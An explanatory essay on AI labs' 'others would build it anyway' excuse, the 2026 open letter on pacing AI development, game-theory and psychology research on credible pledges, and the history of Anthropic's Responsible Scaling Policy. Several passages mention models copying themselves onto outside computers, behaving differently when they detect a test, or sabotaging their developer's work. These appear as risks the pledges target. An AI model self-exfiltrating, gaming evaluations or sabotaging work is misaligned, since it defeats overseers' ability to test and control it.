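A shared moral rule may limit the effect of the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, a 2017 working paper by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, reported that people didn't use the excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but did when there was no such norm. The published version (2023) says only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse's effect.

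A norm doesn't always help, though. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) compared markets where each trader could exchange only one item with markets where traders could exchange several. Moral restraint collapsed completely in the multi-unit markets, even though participants shared a norm against trading. The main reason was that they thought others would trade anyway. Companies developing AI are in a weaker position than the traders in either market, because there isn't yet a settled norm against training a more powerful model.

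These experiments all measured how people behave when they have the excuse, not how much others trust someone who offers it, so they don't show that a lab leader loses trust by saying "others would build it anyway". There are reasons to expect some loss. Falk and colleagues observe that the excuse depends on consequentialist reasoning, since a person who keeps to rules would refuse whatever others did. Ziegler's traders also broke a rule they accepted, which suggests that people can use the excuse and still disapprove of the act. A direct test would describe the same lab leader to people with and without the excuse and ask whether they would trust the leader with something of their own.

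### The dispute in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said that AI labs, itself included, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In late July employees of the frontier labs published an open letter on the same subject, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, and asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

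The letter had 1,224 signers when the blogger Zvi reproduced it the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Another commentator roughly estimated from LinkedIn staff numbers that nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed. Senior people signed at a much higher rate than their colleagues.

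The signers asked only for the means to slow down later, though NDTV described their letter as a call for a slowdown. Zvi thinks so many people signed this limited request because those who disagree about the danger can agree to prepare for it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter was too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers wouldn't open a joint statement by praising its potential.

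One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that everyone must coordinate because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Saying that companies aren't willing to stop alone is different from saying that they can't, and much of the argument that autumn was about this difference.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on technology, said that companies worried about their models don't need anyone's permission to slow down. In NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026), Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had slowed down "multiple times in our history", but he didn't say what it had slowed, when or for how long. He argued that one company's restraint wouldn't relieve the pressure on the rest of the industry.

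Sacks suspects that the labs want the state to protect them from competition, according to Hindustan Times. Amodei says that a voluntary joint slowdown needs at least a waiver from competition law, because a court might treat it as collusion. He may well be right about the law, but a company that slows down by itself doesn't need a waiver.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, makes a similar reply for very different reasons. He puts the chance of human extinction at about one half, and is one of twelve current and former lab employees whose interviews the non-profit Palisade Research published that autumn. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, he told Reuters that the companies overstate how much this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. In an interview summarised by Tom Reed, he said that progress should slow now,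 and that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough to slow frontier AI development substantially.

Irving is right that nothing physically or legally forces a company to train its next model. It is harder to say whether stopping alone would do much good. In the invented table, one lab's exit removes one point of risk, but the example leaves out how others might respond. Rivals could no longer cite that lab as a reason to hurry, and politicians might take its warnings more seriously. Or its researchers might join a rival, and the other labs could treat its exit as an opportunity. Clark's case depends on the second outcome and Irving's on something closer to the first. No leading lab has stopped for good, so neither has been tested.

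### Why worried people stay

Some of the Palisade interviewees share the fear and still work at labs. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Asked why he stays, he said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the danger.

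Nanda's reason is better than the general claim that someone else would do it. He works on safety, so he can ask what his own research adds, and his answer commits him to leaving if he changes his mind. His reasoning doesn't automatically extend to his employer. A safety researcher could lower the risk while working for a company that raises it overall, like the one that brings the total from 10% to 11% by taking part. Good safety work may even make a lab's models easier to sell.

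Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in the series, by contrast, left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of what she said because a lab pays her.

The interviewees aren't a representative sample of the industry. Palisade found them through its own contacts, people on safety teams are over-represented, and Palisade had published only 12 of its 22 interviews. It also says it broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon. The interviews show how some thoughtful people justify staying or leaving, but not how common each justification is.

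By November the argument was becoming less persuasive inside the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarises an Axios report based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. Some employees suspected that their leaders were too focused on winning the race to care whether unreleased models were safe, and some wanted all new training to stop. A company can use the race as an excuse only if its own staff believe that it would rather not be racing.

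### From excuse to offer

If rivals are the only thing preventing a company from stopping, the company should be ready to stop as soon as they do. It can publicly commit to stopping if specific rivals also stop, and say how this would be checked. The company would still be predicting that others will otherwise build the technology, as in the replaceability argument, but it would also be telling them what they would have to do to make that prediction false.

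To make a useful offer, a lab has to name the other parties, say what stopping means, and explain how everyone will check. It might write, "We won't train a model larger than our current one as long as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do the same. Inspectors we choose together will examine the computing records at every company's data centres. If they find a breach, any of us may resume training larger models after thirty days." Readers could then question the terms, perhaps by asking why xAI isn't on the list or whether a company could hide a training run from the inspectors.

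In the invented table, each of the four labs would remove one point of risk by giving up its place in the race alone, or ten if the other three accepted its offer. More generally, according to OpenAI's older page, developers are more likely to take precautions if they are confident that their competitors will too. An offer with inspections is one way to give them that confidence.

The hardest part of a mutual deal to stop is checking that each side keeps it. NDTV notes that some people fear a rival would break such a deal in secret, and Amodei argues in his essay that autocracies wouldn't stop, partly because there is no real enforcement mechanism. Clark told NPR that Anthropic has no outside party that can "validate what we're saying", and he pointed to US–Soviet arms talks as evidence that bitter rivals can limit a shared danger. The tools that the July signers asked for would make a conditional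 offer easier to check, though neither their letter nor Anthropic's call to prepare commits any company to stopping.

An offer commits a company to little if it knows that its rivals will refuse. A lab could demand that every developer in the world stop first, or insist on inspections that no government would accept, and then go on building while pointing to its offer. This is harder to do when only a few parties have to agree. If Irving is right that fewer than ten leaders could slow the frontier, a lab doesn't need to wait for everyone. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and signed the July letter, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

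A company may have an honest reason not to publish exact terms, since competition lawyers could see the offer as an invitation to collude. It can still send the terms to governments and ask them to convene the talks. A company that does neither gives listeners some reason to doubt that it keeps building because of its rivals.

Even a sincere offer doesn't settle what a lab should do before anyone accepts it. George could support a treaty against chemical weapons and still have to decide whether to work on them in the meantime. A lab whose offer has gone unanswered is again relying on its rivals' conduct to excuse its own, and it still has to show that its part in the race lowers the risk.

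## What makes a public commitment believable

When a company offers to stop if its rivals stop, the rivals have to guess whether it really would, perhaps with a new model half trained and investors waiting. Regulators, customers and employees have to make a similar guess about any pledge on AI safety.

### How far different pledges bind

Suppose a company is worried that its models might copy themselves onto computers it doesn't control. It could make any of these pledges, which run from the least binding to the most:

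| Kind of pledge | Example | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | "We aim to prevent our models from copying themselves." | Almost anything, as long as it says it is trying |
| If-then commitment with an escape clause | "If a model can copy itself, we will stop training it until we have a fix, unless a rival is about to release one like it." | Carry on once it has a fix, or once it decides that a rival is close |
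| If-then commitment without an escape clause | "If a model can copy itself, we will stop training it until we have a fix." | Carry on once it has a fix |
| Red line | "We will never train a model that can copy itself." | Train only models that can't |
| Pledge that outsiders can check or enforce | "We will never train a model that can copy itself, and government inspectors may test our models and shut our data centres if we do." | Break the pledge and risk a shutdown |

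An escape clause can cancel the whole pledge. In the example, the company itself decides whether a rival is close, and in a race some rival nearly always is. The escape clause may also be outside the pledge, as when a strict-looking pledge appears in a policy that the company "may update at any time."

Outsiders can enforce a mild pledge as well as a strict one, so an if-then commitment backed by inspectors may restrain a company more than a red line on its website that it can delete at any time.

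### Giving up the choice

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling explained why a threat or promise is more believable when its maker can't easily go back on it. One of his examples is a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises not to, but the promise is worthless because he will have good reason to break it once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim could confess to something the kidnapper could blackmail him with. The kidnapper could then safely let him go, because the victim would suffer if he talked.

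Similarly, an army's threat to stand and fight is more believable if the army has burned the bridge behind it. Schelling also saw that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, since few people would sign a contract with a company they couldn't sue.

A lab that promises to halt training may mean it, but when the time comes, it may stand to lose billions of dollars and its lead over its rivals by halting. Outsiders have more reason to believe the lab if it has already arranged to lose something by continuing to train. For instance, it could sign contracts that let its customers leave with a refund if it breaks its promise.

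Such an arrangement is a costly signal, an act that shows intent because someone without that intent would not accept the loss it involves. Jacob Coxon also sent a costly signal by forfeiting his Anthropic shares, but he had already given them up when he spoke, whereas a lab that only announces a future halt has not yet given up anything.

### The sealed envelope

People can also earn trust by not working out whether it pays to keep their word. Most of us like a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and are a little wary of one who asks how long it is. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, use this example to introduce a model called the envelope game. Each round goes as follows:

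1. Chance decides how much Player 1 would gain this round by betraying Player 2. A note in a sealed envelope records the amount, which is usually low but sometimes high.
2. Player 1 opens the envelope or leaves it sealed.
3. Player 1 cooperates or betrays Player 2.
4. Player 2, who has seen both choices, ends the game or continues. If Player 2 continues, there is another round with probability w.

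Player 1 gets a payoff of *a* for cooperating. If she betrays Player 2, she gets *c_l* when the temptation is low, which happens with probability *p*, and *c_h* when it is high. Player 2 gains *b* if she cooperates and loses heavily if she betrays him.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is 1, c_l is 2, c_h is 30 and w is 0.9, and that the temptation is low 90% of the time. Suppose also that Player 2 gains 1 from cooperation and loses 20 from a betrayal. With a partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low, Player 2 would lose an average of 1.1 a round, because (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 20) = −1.1, and would be better off not playing.

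If Player 1 cooperates in every round, she can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to a/(1 − w), or 10. Now suppose Player 2 ends the game whenever she opens the envelope. Once she has looked, the relationship is over, so she may as well betray Player 2 whatever the note says. That brings her (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 30) = 4.8 on average. She does better to leave the envelope sealed and keep cooperating. In general, neither player gains by departing from this arrangement if:

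a/(1 − w) ≥ (p × c_l) + ((1 − p) × c_h)

If Player 2 doesn't mind Player 1 looking and leaves only after a betrayal, Player 1 will eventually open the envelope and find 30. She will take it, because she expects only 10 from continuing to cooperate. Cooperation survives looking only if a/(1 − w) ≥ c_h, which means the expected value of continuing must at least match the largest temptation. If she doesn't look, it only has to match the average temptation.

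The size of the high temptation therefore decides whether looking matters:

| High temptation | Average temptation | Does cooperation last if Player 1 never looks? | Does it last if she looks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.6 | yes | yes |
| 30 | 4.8 | yes | no |
| 100 | 11.8 | no | no |

With a high temptation of 8, Player 2 has no reason to mind a partner who calculates. Refusing to look at the temptation earns trust when betrayal is occasionally very tempting but not tempting enough to outweigh the relationship on average. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, and in some runs cooperating without looking took over. People might therefore come to feel that calculating is wrong without knowing why. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies the idea to a game played only once.

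The model fits AI companies only in part. Hoffman and colleagues assume that Player 2 can see whether Player 1 has looked at the costs, which is plausible for people, who often reveal it by hesitating or asking questions. Companies work out their costs in private meetings, so outsiders have to take a lab's word if it claims never to do so.

The envelope contains only Player 1's own gain. Hoffman and colleagues say we want politicians to count the likely deaths before they invade a country, but not to consider their chances of re-election. By the same reasoning, a lab leader opens the envelope by asking what a pause would do to the share price, but not by publishing an estimate of the danger to the public.

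The bottom row of the table may describe a race to superintelligence. A company that expects to own the most valuable technology ever made faces an enormous temptation. If it also expects the race to end within a few years, it has less reason to protect its long-term relationship with the public. With w at 0.5, steady cooperation is worth only 2 and fails in every row, whether or not the company looks.

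### Testing whether calculation costs trust

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea in two experiments. In each, one participant decided whether to help somebody at a cost, and another then decided how much to trust the first. In one experiment, the first participant could choose whether to find out exactly what helping would cost. In the other, the researchers timed how long the first participant spent considering the cost.

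People were more likely to help without checking, or without pausing for long, when the other participant would learn how they had decided. Observers trusted these uncalculating helpers more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the cost-checking experiment with 1,306 pairs of British participants. Player A had 10 pence and could spend some of it to help a person whose partner had cheated them. A knew that helping would cost between 0 and 10 pence and could check the exact cost, which was always 5 pence. A then played a trust game with Player B, who could send A any part of another 10 pence.

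When B couldn't see whether A had checked the price, 78% of people in A's role checked it, compared with 69% when B could see. So people seem to expect that not checking looks good.

It is much less clear that they are right. B sent 63% of the money to helpers who hadn't checked and 61% to those who had, a gap that could easily be chance. Among participants who had understood the instructions very well, the figures were 68% and 63%, a difference that was just statistically significant. Helpers who hadn't checked did deserve more trust, since they gave back 49% of what they received, compared with 44% for those who had. FORRT lists one other attempt to replicate the 2016 study, and that attempt failed.

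Engeler and Raihani expected people to judge calculation differently when it concerned someone else's welfare. In another experiment, A could check how much a punishment would hurt a cheat before imposing it. B sent 48% to punishers who had checked and 46% to those who hadn't, a difference that could again be due to chance. It is still sensible to distinguish between weighing your own welfare and weighing other people's, but this experiment didn't confirm that the distinction affects trust.

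Refusing to calculate has at most a small effect on trust, at least among strangers playing for small sums of money. The original footbridge experiments found a much wider gap in trust between rule-keepers and consequentialists, so a lab would probably lose more trust by endorsing harm to other people than by admitting that it has worked out what a pledge will require it to give up.

### The price of a broken promise

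Gneezy and Epley (2014) report in *Worth Keeping but Not Exceeding* that people lose more by breaking a promise than they gain by exceeding one. Chicago Booth describes one of their experiments, in which 60 undergraduates could earn money by solving up to 40 puzzles but didn't have time to finish them all. Each got a volunteer who promised to solve 10, but the researchers had secretly told some volunteers to solve only 5 and others to solve 15.

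In Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises*, participants rated their happiness on a scale from −5 to 5 at about −3 after a broken promise, 4 after a kept one and 3 after an exceeded one. *Time* reports that people tend to see someone who breaks a promise as more selfish, less generous and less fair.

Gneezy and Epley think exceeding a promise earns little extra credit because people put a high value on a kept promise, not because they ignore extra effort. A critic writing for Big Think thought the paper had found very little, and a lab's pledge to the public is very different from a student's promise to solve puzzles. If the results do apply to labs, a lab that promises a six-month pause and pauses for nine months would earn little extra credit, while one that pauses for only three would lose a lot. A lab would then do best to promise only what it is sure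 it can do.

A company caught doing something it has criticised others for can also lose trust for its hypocrisy. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, argue that people dislike hypocrites because condemning a wrong implies that you don't commit it yourself. In their experiments, condemning a wrong made a person seem good, even more than directly claiming to behave well did. In one example, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, participants thought worse of somebody who illegally downloaded music if that person had condemned illegal downloads than if they had falsely denied making any.

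By that reasoning, a lab that calls its rivals reckless also implies that it is more careful. If it then skips its own safety tests, it may lose more trust than a lab that skipped the same tests but had never criticised anyone.

Admitting the inconsistency helps. In the fourth study, participants read about people who condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants judged these "honest hypocrites" no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet about it. The admission removed the extra blame for hypocrisy, but not the blame for the act. A lab leader who says "this race is dangerous, and we are in it" avoids sending a false signal, though listeners may still object to the racing.

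Some admissions appear to backfire. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) summarises research by Huppert and colleagues (2023), who found that people judge someone who openly takes a nuanced moral position even more harshly than a hypocrite. This can be true even if people respond well to someone who admits breaking a rule, because saying "I broke the rule" is different from saying "I think the rule has exceptions." Together, these responses would give labs a bad incentive, because a lab could win more trust by announcing an absolute rule than by publishing its exceptions, and would be penalised only if someone caught it using one.

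### When the rule turns out to be wrong

People who make pledges about AI can't foresee all the facts that will matter. Suppose a lab promises never to release a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because criminals could exploit them. Two years later, criminals have such models anyway, and hospitals need a good one to find the flaws first. Keeping the promise would leave patients less safe, but breaking it would make people slower to believe the lab's next one. A company that expects to face this choice may make a vaguer pledge or none at all.

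The argument against flexibility is that outsiders learn little from a rule that a lab can revise at will. They learn what the lab wants today, but they need to know what it will do when it wants something else. The lab will most want to revise the rule when the rule stops it from doing something profitable.

Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, illustrate the trade-off between flexible and rigid rules with two flatmates, Alice and Bob. If each cleans whenever it seems fair, nobody has to scrub the bathroom while ill, but when Alice says she is too busy, Bob can't tell whether it's true. If the rule is that Alice cleans every Sunday, Bob can see at once when she hasn't, but she will sometimes have to clean when she ought to be resting.

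Their mathematical model shows how many people would exploit the flexible arrangement. It measures patience by how much a person values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. In the paper's example, doing your share normally lowers your payoff by 0.5 now, and the trust you earn raises your next payoff by 2. Under a strict rule, anyone who values the next round at least 25% as much as the present one does their share (0.5 / 2 = 0.25). If people accept good excuses and a false excuse works 40% of the time, a cheat loses trust only 60% of the time, and the threshold rises to about 42% (0.5 / (0.6 × 2)). People whose patience lies between 25% and 42% would therefore follow a strict rule but cheat under a flexible one.

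The strict rule wastes effort, because it pushes some people to contribute when the burden on them outweighs the benefit to everyone else. Lie-Panis and colleagues therefore expect flexible rules among friends and family, and where excuses are easy to check, as with a broken arm. They expect strict rules among strangers, and where excuses are hard to check.

A frontier lab that breaks a pledge may truthfully say that a rival was about to release something worse, or that its old test was too sensitive, but outsiders usually can't check because the evidence is confidential. Most Americans also distrust the leaders of AI companies. On this model, the public should therefore prefer strict pledges from them. But the model may not fit labs, because the people in it can't rewrite the rule and a lab can.

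Letting companies depart from a pledge for good reasons would be safer if outsiders could check their excuses. Suppose that 100 companies make the same pledge. Later, 20 of them have a good reason to depart from it, and another 24 invent one. If the public believes all the good reasons and 40% of the invented ones, about 10 of the 30 companies it excuses are cheating. If an inspector with access to the companies' test results accepts all the good reasons but only 10% of the invented ones, about 2 of the 22 excused companies are cheating, so the public can more safely accept an excuse.

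### What to look for in a pledge

A believable pledge needs a clear trigger, so that everyone can tell when it applies. "If our models become dangerous" lets the company decide what counts as dangerous, so a clearer trigger would be "if a model copies itself to an outside computer in more than one of 100 test runs." The company also has to promise to run the test, or it could avoid the trigger by never checking. A company can earn trust by choosing not to calculate how much profit it would lose by keeping its pledge, but not by choosing not to check for danger to other people.

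The pledge should also state who can change it, for what reasons and with how much notice. A company can reasonably keep the right to tighten its rules at once. Looser rules should take longer to adopt and should not apply to a model already in training, because the company has most to gain from weakening its rules during training.

A lab's public commitment is believable only if someone outside the lab checks that it was kept. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2014), participants chose to split money generously or meanly before playing a trust game. Some could then show their partner only their true choice, while others could lie about it. Generosity persuaded partners more when it was reliably revealed and the person hadn't known that the trust game was coming. Mean participants lied when they could, and went on to betray their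 partners' trust. A lab's own report that it kept its pledge is less convincing because a dishonest lab would say the same. A checker whom the lab pays and can dismiss is only a little better.

Finally, the penalty for breaking the pledge has to be large enough to cancel the gain. In the invented envelope game, Player 1 betrays Player 2 when she finds 30 in the envelope because cooperation is worth only 10 to her. If a court would fine her 20 or more, betrayal no longer benefits her, and Player 2 doesn't need to care whether she looks. This matters for AI because outsiders can see whether a company has something to lose, even though they can't see whether it is calculating.

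A pledge with all these features might read: "If government-appointed testers find that a model copies itself to an outside computer in more than one of 100 runs, we will stop training it within a day. We will resume only when they find that it no longer does. We will give a year's notice before loosening this rule, and no change will apply to a model already in training. We have placed $5 billion with a court, which will pay it to the public if the testers find we have broken this promise."

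The testers might still miss something, or a model might behave differently when it detects a test. A $5 billion deposit may also be too small if the company thinks finishing first is worth a hundred times as much. In that case, perhaps no deposit the company could afford would be large enough, and a law letting a regulator shut down the training would be a better safeguard.

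## What became of AI developers' public commitments

The pledge with government testers and a $5 billion deposit is invented, but frontier labs have made real pledges. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards did not keep up. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, and people still disagree about whether it broke its commitment.

### How Anthropic promised to pause

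Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. "Scaling" means making AI systems more capable, with more computing power or better methods. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. A program that only plays chess is at level 1. Anthropic's model at the time, Claude 2, was at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but didn't seem to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own.

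Each level required safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to make it unlikely that criminals could steal the weights. Before releasing one, it had to have world-class experts try to get seriously dangerous help from it and fail. Anthropic therefore promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow these safety procedures.

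The policy also set out a procedure for pausing. Anthropic would test a model whenever its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed for a sixfold margin between the point where the model would trigger a test and the point where it would be dangerous. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test was too sensitive. If so, staff would write a better test and update the policy before continuing; otherwise, training would wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

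Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, though the company expected most amendments to be "incremental". Anthropic could also imagine loosening the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state rushing towards a catastrophe that AI could help prevent. It would then consult governments and publish its case as far as possible. It did not accept ordinary competition as an excuse, writing in a footnote on how to measure risk that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

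Anthropic presented all this as a firm pledge. Its response to the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, described the policy as protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of extinction risk caused the controversy of September 2026, defended the policy in similar terms. When a critic complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear when it would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the promise, which he said was in big bold type on the second page.

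Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him. Hubinger's remark is public, but Habryka's account is the only source for the private conversations.

### The clause about rivals

Anthropic broadened the emergency exception in its policy when it rewrote the document in October 2024, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Its stated reason was the replaceability argument that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did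 so, Anthropic would acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate them.

This clause nearly reverses the 2023 footnote. It was also in a footnote, and Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards in the opening paragraph of the same document. Williams and Freund conclude that the clause made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle, which someone who read only the summary wouldn't have known.

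Anthropic also revised smaller rules. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), in 2024 it admitted to several lapses, including finishing a round of tests three days late, and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. In May 2025 it decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, and it put the level 3 safeguards into effect the same month.

The policy did change what Anthropic built, however. When the company could no longer argue convincingly that a model's biological knowledge was harmless, it applied the stricter safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. It says it developed increasingly accurate filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons to comply. Anthropic could add these safeguards without halting its main work, though, so the case didn't show whether it would keep the promise if that required a halt.

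### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that the old policy had encouraged other companies to adopt similar frameworks, and that governments, including California's and New York's, had begun requiring developers to publish them. But the company had expected clearer tests and faster government action than it got.

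Claude had passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. The safeguards for later levels also looked too demanding for one company. Anthropic pointed to a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

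Anthropic also argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew the pledge in anticipation of what a rival might do, whereas the earlier clause required a rival to have passed a threshold or be about to.

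| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards aren't ready** | Pause training or withdraw the model if interim measures aren't enough, subject to the clause about rivals | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| **Theft of weights by states** | Anthropic must guard against it at the higher thresholds | Anthropic recommends such protection for the whole industry |
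| **Automated AI research** | A threshold at the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, and another at a dramatic acceleration of progress | One threshold, at the ability to fit two years of progress into one |
| **Plans** | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| **Reporting** | Summaries when Anthropic releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones |

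Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain or improve them. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy started with strict future safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards that Anthropic strengthens if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay apply only to a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have contained the risk. It will then delay, if necessary, to match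 their safety. A clear lead may be brief, and strong evidence about every such competitor would be hard to get. Anthropic decides for itself whether either condition holds.

The Risk Reports bring the policy closer to the calculations in expected-value arguments. In each one, Anthropic must state whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why. If it relies on the argument that its rivals are just as dangerous, it must also describe what it knows about them and what it has done to encourage regulation, and get the report approved by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outsiders therefore learn much more about Anthropic's reasoning than they did in 2023, but they are less able to predict what it will do.

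The timing gave critics another reason for suspicion. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder. Crossing it would have obliged the company to show that it had made the danger from a model with harmful goals acceptably low. Version 3.0 abolished that threshold, though Anthropic did publish a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

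Anthropic has kept changing its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In the July version it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy doesn't cover, and promised to disclose every redaction in the public reports. But in version 3.0 Anthropic had promised the unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and by July it guaranteed them only to a group of at least 200 employees, with minimally redacted versions for the others.

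### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that the policy was always open to revision. He had suggested escape clauses in his 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments. He concedes that people could easily believe Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he says that getting one company to pause voluntarily was never a core goal. He hoped the pledges would push companies to build safeguards and give regulators something to copy.

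Karnofsky also thinks the old pledge encouraged the wrong behaviour. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop work for years, so staff were under great pressure to conclude that no model had crossed one. He says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. He now prefers ambitious but achievable goals, because nobody knows enough about future AI to choose binding rules well.

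Habryka agrees with much of this. He calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but says that people who break promises should be held to account. He thinks Anthropic's staff benefited when outsiders believed the pledge, because it won them social acceptance for working at a company in the AI race. Ruben Bloom, another critic, recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company wouldn't push the frontier of AI. When it did, they told him the Responsible Scaling Policy was the reason not to worry. Some critics add that people chose jobs because of the pledge. Karnofsky answers that he has seen few specifics about who promised what, and who relied on it.

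The policy's text partly supports both sides. Anthropic reserved the right to revise the policy, so a careful reader couldn't have taken it as unbreakable. But that right didn't make the pledge conditional on what rivals did. In 2023 Anthropic told readers to expect incremental changes, and removing the general commitment to pause wasn't an incremental change. People who relied on the first version therefore have a stronger complaint than those who relied on the policy after October 2024, when they could have read the clause about rivals.

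Karnofsky's point about incentives is a good argument against letting a company judge its own test results, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop the pause. Outside testers with nothing to lose from a pause could have made the decision. They would have faced the same ambiguous results, but they could have responded as Anthropic did when it applied the level 3 safeguards as a precaution. Version 3.0 doesn't remove the incentive either, because a finding that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research can still oblige Anthropic to delay or to submit to an outside review.

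In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises, which he thinks is better than breaking them silently or rewriting the policy just before a release. But he argues that abandoning the pledge still does harm, because people had relied on it and future agreements between labs and governments will now be harder to reach. He regards what is left of the policy as statements of intent.

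Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind its rivals, kept it and eventually used the clause about rivals, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because the clause would have tempted the company to claim that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They still worry that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

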